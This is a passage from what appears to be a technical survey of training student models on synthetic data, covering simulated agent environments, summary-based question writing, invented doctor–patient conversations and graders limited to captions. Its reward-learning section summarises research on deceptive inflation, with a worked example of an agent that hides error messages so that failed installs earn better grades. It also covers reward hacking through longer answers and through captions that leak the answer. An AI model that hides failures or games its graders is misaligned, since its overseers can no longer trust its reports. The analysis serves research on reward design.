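A larger set, with 100 commands for each number of changes, gave similar results. The models were right 53–81% of the time with one change, 22–39% with two, and 1–6% with five. Models released since then may do better. Training on this task also helps a little. A student with only 4 billion weights, trained on about 6,000 recorded commands, beat all seven models on commands with up to four changes, but was right only 2% of the time with five.

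It is less clear how much these errors matter for students. EnvSimBench tests single commands and trains no agents on the models' predictions. A forgotten payment record does no harm if nobody looks at the payments again in that episode. This may partly explain why Simia's students did well, since agents mostly read immediate replies, which models predict much better.

### Simulated and real training compared

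*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, is the most extensive test of simulated training. The team trained models specifically to be simulators, using more than 10 million logs of agents working in real environments. Given a log and the agent's next action, the simulator predicts what the environment will return. It covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, phone apps and software tools.

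They also built a test of 2,170 such predictions and marked it more leniently than EnvSimBench does. File contents and calculation results had to match the real reply, but a time or a process number only had to be plausible. Real replies were still hard to predict. The larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 averaged 58.3, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities measured.

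The team then used the simulator for reinforcement learning and tested the students in real environments. The first experiment concerned agents that use software tools. The table shows the results on Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, two tests made up of tasks that take many steps.

| Training of the 35B student | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| With the simulator | 31.5 | 24.6 |
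| With the simulator, a summary of the hidden state and instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

Plain simulation barely helped. The team attributes this to the simulator lacking the information to reply faithfully, summarised as "State is the bottleneck". In the third row, the simulator's prompt included a summary of the system's state behind the original log, such as database contents and who had permission to do what.

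The prompt in the third row also included instructions to make the tasks harder, for example by returning errors or incomplete results. The experiment changed task difficulty and knowledge of the state at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Knowing the state better would explain why the replies became more reliable, and the added errors would have taught the student to recover from problems that rarely appear in logs of successful work.

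The quality of the simulator mattered too. In another experiment, the team trained the same kind of student on 4,000 simulated tasks for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the student's score rose from 65.4 to 66.7 on one test and stayed at about 48 on another. With the specially trained simulator, the scores rose to 69.7 and 55.0.

For web search, the team built 1,000 fictional settings, each based on a database of 300 to 500 consistent facts, such as a ranking of smartphones in 2029. The simulator wrote the search results and web pages. Because the facts were fictional, the student could not answer from memory and had to search. It was also less likely to learn invented claims as facts about the real world, which is a risk when a simulator makes up plausible results for real searches.

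The student's score on WideSearch, which involves collecting facts from the real web into tables, rose from 34.0 to 50.3 after it trained in these fictional worlds. This is the clearest evidence that an invented world can teach useful skills, since everything the student read during reinforcement learning was false.

A student that trained with a live search engine reached only 45.6. The simulator had instructions to leave full answers out of its short search results, so the student that trained with it had to open the pages, and went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. The live search engine often gave the answer in its results, and the student that used it went down to 1.5 pages per task. This comparison doesn't show that simulated search is better in general, because it covers only the first 60 steps of training, and a live search engine with shortened summaries might also have trained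 the student to open more pages.

### Environments written as code

A developer can have a language model write a program once that produces the replies, instead of having the model make up each one. The program keeps its state in a database, so a booked seat stays booked. In Wang, Xu and colleagues' *Agent World Model* (2026), a language model starts from a short scenario, such as an online shop, and lists tasks that users might want done. It then designs database tables for those tasks, fills them with sample data, and writes the tools that read and change them. If the code fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again.

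This produced 1,000 environments with an average of 35 tools each. Generating 100 of them with GPT-5 cost about $57. Each environment can run as often as training requires, whereas a simulator may need to call a language model for every reply.

The customers in such a database are invented, like Nina Cho, and the language model may have invented the rules too. If it writes that every ticket is refundable, the program will apply that rule every time. This consistency can make the mistake easier to learn, whereas a simulator's varying answers about refunds might partly average out. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having one model search for the documentation of real online tools before another writes the code. A third model tests the result, including whether each command changes the database as it should. Training with only 85 such environments and 2,575 episodes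 improved Qwen3 models by up to 15% on one test of tool use and 8.6% on another that uses real tools.

It is not yet clear that students learn more from code than from simulators. Fang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B in coded environments, using a collection of more than 30,000 tools, and tested it on τ²-Bench. The trained model averaged 51.4% (44.0% on airline tasks and 58.8% on retail), almost the same as Simia's 51.0%. However, Fang and colleagues measured the untrained model at 35.9% and Li and colleagues measured it at 23.8%, so the two set-ups must differ, and neither the final scores nor the gains are directly comparable.

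Some tools can be simulated without a database. *ToolSpace* (2026) builds one for tools that create, change or delete things, but replays stored results for tools such as web search, where one request doesn't affect the next. The simulated tools in *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) run on either fixed rules or a language model.

### Learning a system's rules from its logs

Logs can also help a developer write the code in the first place. Documentation tends to leave out some of a system's limits and the exact errors it returns, but a log of real calls shows them. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *MCP-Persona* to copy personal applications such as Lark, a workplace app with chat and calendars. They built the copies to test agents, but the same method could produce training environments.

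The researchers first used test accounts to send real commands to each application, some valid and others with deliberate faults such as a missing field or contradictory settings. A language model then wrote a program that reproduced the applications' responses. For comparison, the researchers also made a version of the program from the documentation alone.

In a test on 50 real calls to Lark, half of them successful, the program based on logs matched the real application on whether the call should succeed in 94% of cases. The program based on documentation matched it in 58%, and guessing would have matched it in about half. The documentation-based program rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls, in some cases because of restrictions the model had made up, much like the models that rejected valid wildlife sightings.

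But the 94% is weak evidence of how well one can infer a system's state from a log. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues reconstructed the state before each call from the record of that call, including its outcome. If Lark had added an event to a calendar, for instance, the calendar must have existed. A simulator in the middle of an episode has no record of what comes next. Even with hindsight, a log reveals only the parts of the state that affected a reply. It can show that the calendar existed, but not what other meetings were in it if nobody asked.

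## What happens when the teacher reads a summary and not the document?

Suppose a lease lets the tenant keep one cat if the landlord agrees in writing, and a later clause bans dogs. The summary reads "Pets allowed with consent." A teacher that receives only the summary might generate a question about whether the tenant can keep a dog, with the answer that she can if the landlord agrees. The developer pairs this question and answer with the full lease, so the student learns to give an answer that its input contradicts.

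If leases are scarce and summaries plentiful, a developer can also have the teacher write a whole lease to fit a real summary, then train the student to summarise that lease. This leads to different errors because the document is now the invented part.

### Questions from people who had not read the text

People wrote questions from summaries before language models did. For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) hired annotators to write questions and answers about 1,567 books and film scripts. The annotators saw only Wikipedia plot summaries, which averaged about 650 tokens, compared with about 60,000 for the stories themselves. They were told to imagine testing students who had read the story but not the summary.

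Writing questions from summaries was cheaper than paying people to read novels, and the questions were harder. People who write questions while looking at the document tend to turn one sentence into a question and reuse its words, so a model can find the answer by matching words. A summary shares less wording with the story. For *Ghostbusters II*, one question is how Oscar is related to Dana. The summary states that he is her son, but in the script a man admires the baby and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there."

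A 2017 model that answered questions by copying a stretch of text scored 36.3 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human answers, when given summaries of stories. It scored 6.2 when given passages from the stories themselves. A model given only the question scored 13.2.

But Kočiský and colleagues did not systematically check the answers against the stories. A second group of annotators judged 2.3% of the questions unanswerable, but they too had only the summaries.

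Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, avoided this problem by restricting what the question writers read, but not what the answerers read. For their dataset, Qasper, 25 regular readers of language-processing research read a paper's title and abstract and asked what they wanted to know. Another 51 people answered from the full text. They found no answer to 10.2% of the 5,049 questions. Where the evidence was in the text, 55.5% of the answers needed more than one paragraph. The questions also share little wording with the papers. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a standard keyword search ranked the right passage first for only 22.7% of them.

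Unanswerable questions can teach a student model to report that a document doesn't contain the answer. A teacher that writes both question and answer from a summary will rarely produce any, because it already has the answer when it writes the question.

Both datasets are still in use. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), for example, includes them among its tests of models that read long documents.

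### Questions that a model writes from outlines

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) used a similar method to train students to judge whether a claim about a novel is true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet outlined each chapter of 479 out-of-copyright books. The outlines averaged 8,700 tokens per book, compared with 90,000 for the full text. GPT-4o wrote a brief summary of each book. From the outlines and summaries, Claude wrote 19,000 claims in pairs, one true and one subtly false, with reasoning that cited the relevant chapters. The students trained on the claims and reasoning together with the full books.

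For comparison, the researchers had Claude write claims from the whole book. They checked 52 of those claims and 66 of the outline-based ones by hand.

| Problem | From the whole book | From the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Claim wrong about the book, or a faulty true–false pair | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Reasoning cites the wrong chapters | 28.9% | 4.6% |
| Claim quotes the book or names the chapter | 15.4% | 0% |
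| Claim repeats another one | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| None of these | 26.9% | 83.3% |

The first row amounts to six claims per sample, so the outlines made little or no difference to how often a claim was wrong. They mainly helped Claude keep track of where events happened and avoid repeating itself. With the whole book, Claude had more information but lacked the skill to use it well. A model that handles long texts better might not need the outline.

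Training on these claims raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims from the same pipeline. On NoCha, a set of claims that people wrote after reading recent novels, the score rose only from 16.5% to 32.2%. A pair of claims counts only if the model judges both correctly, so guessing would score 25% on either test. Pham and colleagues suggest that human readers ask about small details that an outline leaves out. NoCha's books are also newer and some are much longer, so the missing details may not explain the whole gap.

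On NarrativeQA, Llama gained 1.3 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 5.7. On another set of questions about novels, Llama lost 1.3 points and Qwen gained 7.

Another experiment used short stories of about 740 tokens, which the teacher could read in full. A third student scored 24.1% on NoCha when it trained on claims about these stories, compared with 32.3% when it trained on the novels. Training on long books seems to have helped the student more than having a teacher that had read the full text, although the stories also differed from the novels in style and quality.

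### Questions from excerpts

An excerpt keeps every detail of the pages it covers but leaves out the rest of the document. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher images of 8 to 15 consecutive pages from documents of 32 to 50 pages. The teacher wrote a question and its answer, and the student had to answer it from the whole document.

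A question that is clear within an excerpt can be ambiguous in the full document. "What is the reported revenue?" has one answer in a section about one department, but several in a company's annual report. The researchers therefore required questions to name their location, for example "on pages 20–25". This removes the ambiguity but also gives the student the answer's location, which Pham and colleagues had counted as a fault. People who ask about a long document often don't know which page the answer is on.

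The student still improved. Training on the best mixture of questions, written from only a few pages, raised its average on three tests of long-document question answering from 50.6% to 57.7%. Training it to produce complete and mostly accurate transcripts instead lowered the average to 33.2%. With an extra round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the transcript-trained student reached 53.8%.

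*LongRLVR* (2026) describes a similar dataset of 46,000 questions, which a model wrote from related passages of long documents. Another model rated the questions and answers, and the researchers kept only those rated above 9 out of 10. Before training each student, they also removed questions that it could already answer well from the full document. This step may keep some questions with wrong answers, because if the rest of the document contradicts the teacher's answer, a student that reads everything and answers correctly will appear to have failed.

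### How a summary misleads

Summaries can mislead a teacher in several ways that captions mostly don't, and the lease can illustrate them.

The summary may drop a detail, such as the ban on dogs, and summaries drop some kinds of detail more often than others. *TVShowGuess* (2022) points out that story summaries are mostly about plot, and that few of NarrativeQA's questions are about character. A student trained on such questions gets little practice at working out what a character is like, even though the full story contains plenty of evidence about it.

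A summary can also leave out a hedge. If the lease says the landlord "will normally" agree to a cat, the summary may say the landlord will agree. Summaries tend to err towards certainty, so these errors are unlikely to average out over many documents. None of the studies described here measures how often this happens.

A summary can merge facts from different passages. For example, if one clause of a lease allows a cat and another allows use of the garden, the summary might say that the tenant can keep a cat in the garden. These studies don't measure this either. The closest figure is from *CLIPPER*, where the reasoning for 4.6% of claims cited the wrong chapters, but the claims themselves were correct.

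Finally, an answer can match the summary but still be wrong about the document, like the answer about the dog. The best available estimate of how often this happens is *CLIPPER*'s 9.1%, although that figure includes faulty pairs. In one such pair, which Claude wrote from the whole book, the supposedly false claim was that Anne of Green Gables turned down three proposals because she didn't love the men, which was at least partly true. The estimate rests on only six errors in 66 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%. The pipeline's automatic filter checked claims against the outline, so it couldn't catch mistakes in the outline itself.

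### Inventing the conversation behind a doctor's note

Doctors write notes that summarise their consultations, and many developers want a student model that can write the note from the conversation. Recordings of consultations are private and scarce, so these developers give a teacher model a note and have it invent the conversation. The student then trains with the invented conversation as its input and the note as its target.

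Suppose a doctor's note contains "denies chest pain", which is medical shorthand for the patient saying she has none. The teacher has to fill in who raised the subject, when, and in what words. It will probably have the doctor ask about chest pain and the patient say no. But the patient may have brought it up herself by saying the pain was in her stomach, not her chest. Or she may have said her chest felt tight but she wouldn't call it pain, and the doctor wrote that down as a denial.

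If the teacher chooses the simple version, the student correctly learns to write "no" as "denies chest pain". The invented exchange does little direct harm because the student only reads it, like the made-up birth date in the simulated airline. But the student gets no practice with the patient whose chest feels tight.

An omission is more harmful here. If the teacher leaves the chest pain out of the conversation, the note still records that the patient denies it. The student then learns to write down answers to questions that nobody asked. A later doctor may read such a note and conclude that a colleague has already checked for heart trouble.

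In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model left out or invented facts when turning ambulance reports into conversations. They used 4,417 reports in all. For 43 of them, they gave the model a correct list of the medical facts and asked it to plan the conversation. In its first plans, 98.4% of the facts came from the report, but the plans covered only 71.7% of the report's facts. After several rounds of automatic checks and rewriting, the finished conversations covered 82.8% of the report's facts, and 91.1% of the facts in them matched the report.

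### Conversations that cover too much

Developers try to prevent omissions by making the teacher use everything in the note. In *NoteChat* (2023), Wang, Yao and colleagues had software extract the medical terms from a note into a checklist. Two copies of ChatGPT then played the doctor and the patient, and the program crossed off each term as it came up. A last step rewrote the conversation to follow rules from medical experts, such as that the patient should be the one to describe basic symptoms. *UMASS_BioNLP at MEDIQA-Chat 2023* (2023) also uses prompts that forbid the patient to add anything that isn't in the note.

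Five medical practitioners who reviewed conversations from NoteChat, ChatGPT and GPT-4 thought the conversations covered too much of the notes. In a real visit, some facts in the note, such as laboratory results, never come up in conversation. In one of GPT-4's conversations, the patient explains what her neck scans showed in three positions. In another, the doctor opens by listing past illnesses the patient hasn't mentioned.

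The developer therefore has to choose between leaving the scan results out of the conversation, which trains the student to invent them, and including them, which makes the patients in the training data talk like radiologists.

The right balance is hard to measure by counting facts. When the researchers compared the medical terms in generated and human-made conversations for the same notes, 48% of NoteChat's terms appeared in the human version, against 71% of GPT-4's. Yet the practitioners preferred NoteChat's conversations. Two people would also invent different conversations from the same note, so a term missing from one isn't necessarily a mistake.

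Most of NoteChat's conversations come from published case reports, not clinical notes. Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, and Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that a student trained on them may overtreat people with common illnesses. Other developers have turned case reports into synthetic hospital notes. One such dataset, Asclepius, has 158,114 examples written by GPT-3.5, according to *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025). To write these notes, the teacher starts from a polished article and has to invent the abbreviations and gaps found in notes written in a hurry.

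In *MedSynth* (Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o started with even less information, just the name of a disease. It invented a patient and a note, and then the conversation.

### Tests on acted and real conversations

Most tests of these students use conversations that people acted out or wrote for research. In one of NoteChat's tests, Llama 2 7B wrote notes from such conversations, and the researchers measured word overlap with the reference notes. Training on NoteChat's synthetic conversations alone raised the score only slightly, from 22.1 to 23.8, but adding them to human-made training examples raised it from 38.4 to 43.8.

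MedSynth's synthetic data helped less. One student trained on its 10,035 synthetic pairs plus 67 human-made ones, and another trained on the 67 alone. A jury of three language models preferred the first student's notes in only 52.5% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Ge and colleagues trained a small model to predict the diagnosis as an ambulance conversation unfolds. Its final prediction was right 64.0% of the time after training on 89 human conversations, 77.8% after training on the synthetic conversations, and 82.1% after training on both. A model eight times the size, without this training, was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers call their 60 test conversations real-world, but their comparison of datasets lists the sources of those conversations as role-play.

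Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, found the same gap across the field. Of the 13 projects they present, only one reports its main result on text from real patients, and that project used synthetic data only to add examples of a rare category. They conclude that there is still little evidence from student models trained entirely on synthetic conversations and tested on real ones.

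*ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, October 2026) provides such evidence. It had 300 real consultations from Thailand for training, with transcripts and doctors' notes. The researchers generated 295 synthetic conversations from the notes, which allowed a close comparison between real and synthetic conversations about the same patients. The tests used other real consultations, including 44 from a separate clinic.

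With supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on invented conversations did about as well as the one trained on real transcripts. With reinforcement learning, its notes were more complete. They were also about as accurate as notes by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger model, and covered over 10 percentage points more of the facts from the consultations.

The pipeline avoided the trade-off over scan results by using a new note as the target instead of the doctor's. Other models wrote this note from the conversation the teacher had invented, so it didn't need to mention the chest pain if that never came up.

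The comparison with Gemini probably favors the student, because the reinforcement learning rewarded it on the same automatic measures of completeness and accuracy that the researchers later used to test it. The pipeline learned the usual order of topics from real consultations, so a developer with notes but no recordings might not get the same result.

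## What if the model with the poor view grades answers?

A developer can also let the student write its own answers and train it on another model's grades. Simia trained its agents this way, using simulated rewards. LLaVA's text-only judge graded a student that had already been trained, but such grades can be used for training too.

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number called the reward. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person or a model has marked the better one, then use reinforcement learning to make the student's high-reward answers more probable. Preference training trains the student on the marked pairs without a reward model. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

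A grader that sees only a description can't check details the description leaves out. If a caption omits the dog beside the cyclist, a text-only teacher never writes about the dog in its demonstrations. But a student that sees the image and writes its own answer may mention it, and a text-only grader, like LLaVA's judge, can't tell whether the student saw the dog or invented it. If the grader marks such claims down, the student learns to leave out things it can see, and if the grader accepts them, the student is rewarded as much for invented details as for real ones.

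A grader's blind spots can also do more damage than a teacher's. A student that imitates a teacher mostly makes the teacher's mistakes. Reinforcement learning tries many answers and favours the ones that score best, so the student can learn mistakes that the grader would never make but doesn't penalise.

### Looking good at the expense of doing well

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem for people who grade an AI agent from a log, and the same mathematics applies to a model that grades from a description. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value, and o the log. The evaluator has beliefs B(s′ | o) about which events s′ could have produced that log, and grades the agent by the average value of those events:

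G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | o) G(s′)

Ordinary training maximises the average of the evaluator's grade, G_obs, as if it were the true value, G. The evaluator overestimates the agent by E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G) or underestimates it by E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs).

Lang and colleagues define the two failures by comparing the trained agent with the agent that would actually perform best. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent gets better grades and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the trained agent achieves less but the evaluator underestimates it less, because it has spent effort on looking good. For example, a PhD student overjustifies by spending the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to have any intention.

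At least one of these failures must occur whenever training selects an agent that gets better grades but does worse. The average grade exceeds the average true value by E⁺ − E⁻, so if the grade rises while the value falls, E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. The result also applies to DPO.

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can either stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also switch off error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts another point. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

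The table shows two cases. With even odds, the installation succeeds half the time, and the evaluator gives a 50% probability to a hidden failure when the log doesn't show the outcome. With long odds, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and that probability is 90%.

| Agent's choice | Even odds: true value | Even odds: grade | Long odds: true value | Long odds: grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
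| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With even odds, the agent should log its errors, but it gets the best grade by hiding them, which is deceptive inflation. An admitted failure scores −4, while a silent log scores −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. Moderate suspicion doesn't prevent this, because hiding errors gets the better grade until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

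When an attempt is unlikely to succeed, the agent should stop. But in this example of overjustification, training favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because stopping also leaves a silent log, which the suspicious evaluator grades at −4.4.

A student that describes photographs for a text-only grader could add plausible details that the caption doesn't contradict. It could also pad its answer with details that the caption confirms, even if nobody asked about them.

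### When can training recover the true reward?

Lang and colleagues show that comparisons between logs can still reveal the true values under four assumptions:

1. The evaluator's choices follow a known rule, in which the probability of preferring one log depends on the difference between the two grades.
2. The developer knows the evaluator's beliefs about what each log might conceal.
3. There are enough comparisons to measure how often the evaluator makes each choice.
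4. No other set of rewards would lead to the same choices, apart from those that add the same constant to every total.

Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the result.

The CUDA example violates the last assumption. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of the two cases. Training could therefore assign a very high value to success with errors switched off. In an experiment with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were known, training still produced an agent that hid errors when the odds were even. With long odds the agent made the right choice, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. It also made the right choice in both versions of a second example that had no such ambiguity.

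Few developers could meet these assumptions with human evaluators, who don't form beliefs about everything inside a computer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) notes that weak-to-strong generalization also ignores the evaluator's beliefs, and relies on the student's own tendencies to lead it to the right values. A model's beliefs should be easier to estimate, since a developer can run the model on thousands of descriptions whose originals are available. The paper also suggests combining many cheap grades based on partial views with some expensive ones based on the full view.

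The theory covers only the interaction. *RLHS* (2025) notes that the theory omits the later consequences for users, who may act on a false impression.

### Extra facts for a grader that has the image

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-RLHF, in which the grader received captions as well as the photograph. The researchers paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare answers from a version of LLaVA in 10,000 conversations. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. A reward model trained on these choices sometimes missed hallucinations, and the student learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

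Sun and colleagues then gave the reward model the five COCO captions for each photograph or, for one set of questions, three written explanations of the answer. They also subtracted reward for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The table shows the results for a 7B student. MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general visual ability.

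| Training | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 52.1 |
| Plain reward model | 1.8 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 48.9 |
| With extra facts and penalties | 2.1 | 94.1 | 81.5 | 51.4 |

The plain reward model raised the score from LLaVA-Bench's text-only judge by 7 points without reducing hallucinations on MMHal-Bench, so the higher score looks inflated. The extra facts and penalties improved the MMHal-Bench score a little, but they were added at the same time, so the captions may not have caused the improvement. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench, and the length penalty favours short answers.

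This grader is most likely to misjudge a detail that the captions don't mention and that it can't make out in the image. The trained student gave such a detail when asked where a photograph was taken. It named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that a sign gave the airport's name. The reference answer quotes the sign only as "Welcome to Houston, Texas", which doesn't identify the airport, since Houston has two large ones.

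Sun and colleagues also used the reward model to filter LLaVA's original training examples. Removing between 30% and 70% of them barely changed the scores of a student trained on the rest. One explanation they offer is that filtering gives the student no feedback on its own mistakes. Grading has an advantage over demonstrating here, because a grader can penalise the student's own wrong guesses if it can recognise them.

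### Captions in place of video

*Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes LLaVA-Hound, a video model trained with a grader that saw a caption instead of the video. GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption from ten frames of each video, and ChatGPT wrote questions and reference answers from the captions. The student received the videos and answered each of 20,000 questions six times. ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5 using the caption and the reference answer. Pairing an answer that scored at least 3 with one that scored lower produced 17,000 pairs for DPO, and the scoring cost less than $20.

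DPO raised the student's average on three existing tests of questions about videos from 62.7% to 70.8%. ChatGPT also marked these tests, and the gain ranged from 7 to 10 points depending on its version. The grades themselves seem to have helped, because accuracy on another test fell by 3 points when Zhang and colleagues skipped them and treated the reference answers as preferred and the student's own as rejected.

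As a check on the caption-based grader, GPT-4V scored 980 of the answers using the video frames. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, and the graders agreed on the better answer in just over 70% of pairs, excluding ties. The student therefore improved even though many of its training pairs probably ranked the worse answer higher, which is possible if those errors were mostly random. The caption-based grader also gave lower scores, averaging 2.9 against GPT-4V's 3.5. It may have marked down true details that the captions omitted, but the gap could also exist because the graders were different models.

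A mistake in the caption is harder to average out. If GPT-4V mistook a scooter for a bike, the reference answer will contain "bike" too, and DPO will train the student to prefer "bike" to the correct "scooter". GPT-4V might then repeat its mistake when it checks the grades.

Human checkers can't find such mistakes either if they have only the captions. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), two graduate students rated 200 video descriptions to validate a text-only judge. Their ratings correlated well with the judge's (0.82 for sound and 0.73 for images), but the students hadn't watched the videos.

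### Rewarding a description that is sufficient

Some developers restrict the grader's view on purpose. In Pan, Gan and colleagues' *Ground What You See* (2026), the student writes a plan, a caption of the relevant parts of the image, its reasoning and an answer. A separate language model then receives only the caption and the question, and the student gets an extra reward only if that model answers correctly. A grader that had the image could answer without the caption, so its success would be weak evidence that the caption was good.

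Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the same student's score on VideoHallucer, a test of hallucinations about videos, from 46.5 to 42.3. The full method, which also chose and combined training examples differently, raised it to 50.8, or to 48.6 without the caption reward. On POPE, the caption reward raised the score from 86.6 to 88.7.

*CapRL* (2025) had already used this kind of reward to train models to write captions. If a caption mentions a "red frisbee", a text-only model can answer a question about the frisbee's colour. *CapRL++* (2026) extends the method to video. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), the student answers again from its own description, without the image.

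A caption can also earn the reward by simply stating the answer. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, call this "answer shortcutting" and use another language model to detect it:

caption reward = (1 − leak) × share of correct answers

Here leak is 1 if the caption gives the answer away and 0 if it doesn't. The 7B student's average on eight tests rose from 42.5% to 49.6%, compared with 45.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On one maths test, its perception errors fell by 39%, compared with 8% under the ordinary method. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) instead prevents such leaks by not showing the question to the model that writes the caption.

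Neither remedy detects a false detail that the question doesn't involve. If the caption correctly mentions a red frisbee but adds a dog that isn't there, the text-only model still answers "red" when asked the frisbee's color, and the student gets the full reward. The text-only model can also fill a gap in the caption from general knowledge, as text-only GPT-4 did with the wooden rocking chair, so the student gets the reward for an incomplete caption.

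### When is a caption a useful check?

The argument for caption-based grading is that even an incomplete caption can contradict a wrong answer. For example, the caption "A man rides a bike" is enough to reject an answer about a man on a horse.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) supports this for a simple kind of judgement. A model judged whether students had answered as though an unsuitable image supported their answer, once using the images and once using captions. Most of the captions were written by a model and never reviewed. The two sets of verdicts differed in only 255 of 12,000 cases, and in 162 of those the judge found fault only when using the caption. But it is easy to tell from a caption that a street scene can't answer a question about an X-ray. LLaVA-Hound's grader had to choose between two answers about the same video, which depends on finer details, and it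 agreed with GPT-4V much less often than the two sets of verdicts agreed with each other.

The check also depends on how the grader treats details that the caption doesn't mention. Suppose it adds a point for each detail the caption confirms, subtracts a point for each one it contradicts, and ignores the rest. If captions confirm a share a of true details and contradict a share b of false ones, a guess with probability q of being true earns on average

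aq − b(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above b/(a + b). If a and b are equal, the student gains only from details that are more likely true than false, so incomplete captions weaken the training signal but don't distort it. However, captions mostly list what is present, so they confirm true details more often than they contradict false ones. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the student gains from any guess with more than a one in five chance of being true. Subtracting four points for each contradiction would bring the threshold back to one half, but the developer would have to estimate a and b by comparing some captions with their images.

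The caption's errors also need to differ from the student's. A caption by a person or an unrelated model can expose a mistake that the student makes often, while a caption by a closely related model may repeat it. *VCap* (2026) argues that the quality and coverage of a reference caption limit rewards based on matching it. Its own reward treats completeness and correctness as separate factors, so that a weak or incomplete reference should not change which captions get the highest reward.

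## How do grounding checks find the errors, and what do they miss?

A grounding check can tell whether a detail the teacher invented is true only if it uses information the teacher lacked. Suppose a teacher that sees only a photograph's caption writes that the cyclist is wearing a helmet. A second language model with the same caption can point out that the caption doesn't mention a helmet, but only a check that uses the photograph can tell whether the cyclist is wearing one. Deleting everything the caption doesn't support would also remove the additions that happen to be right.

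| Check | What it adds to the teacher's information | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector | The image | Wrong actions, relations and makes of object |
| Vision-language model as judge | The image | Small visual errors |
| Entailment by the source | The full document | Exceptions in distant passages |
| Execution or replay | The running system's response | Bad reasoning that still succeeds |
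| Agreement between attempts | Nothing, unless the attempts use the real input | Mistakes that the attempts share |
| Human audit | Whatever input the auditors receive | Rare errors |

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 claims, 30% of them unsupported by the student's input. A check catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. That leaves 6,000 bad claims and 63,000 good ones, so 8.7% of the remaining claims are bad. In general, if e is the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of good claims it rejects,

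bad share after filtering = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Now suppose that half of the unsupported claims are of a kind the check can't detect, such as false claims about what someone is doing. The check still catches 80% of the other half. The filtered dataset then contains 15,000 undetectable claims and 3,000 that the check missed, so 22.2% of it is bad.

A second check of the same kind would hardly help. Even if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would lower the share of bad claims only to 21.6% and delete another 6,300 good claims. An equally accurate check that covered the other half of the errors would lower the share to 9.6% while deleting the same number of good claims.

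Most checks produce a score, so the developer chooses a cut-off, which determines how many good claims the check wrongly flags. *Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (2026), which compares methods for detecting hallucinated objects, sets each method's cut-off so that the method flags 10% of the mentions that are not hallucinated.

### Looking for the named objects

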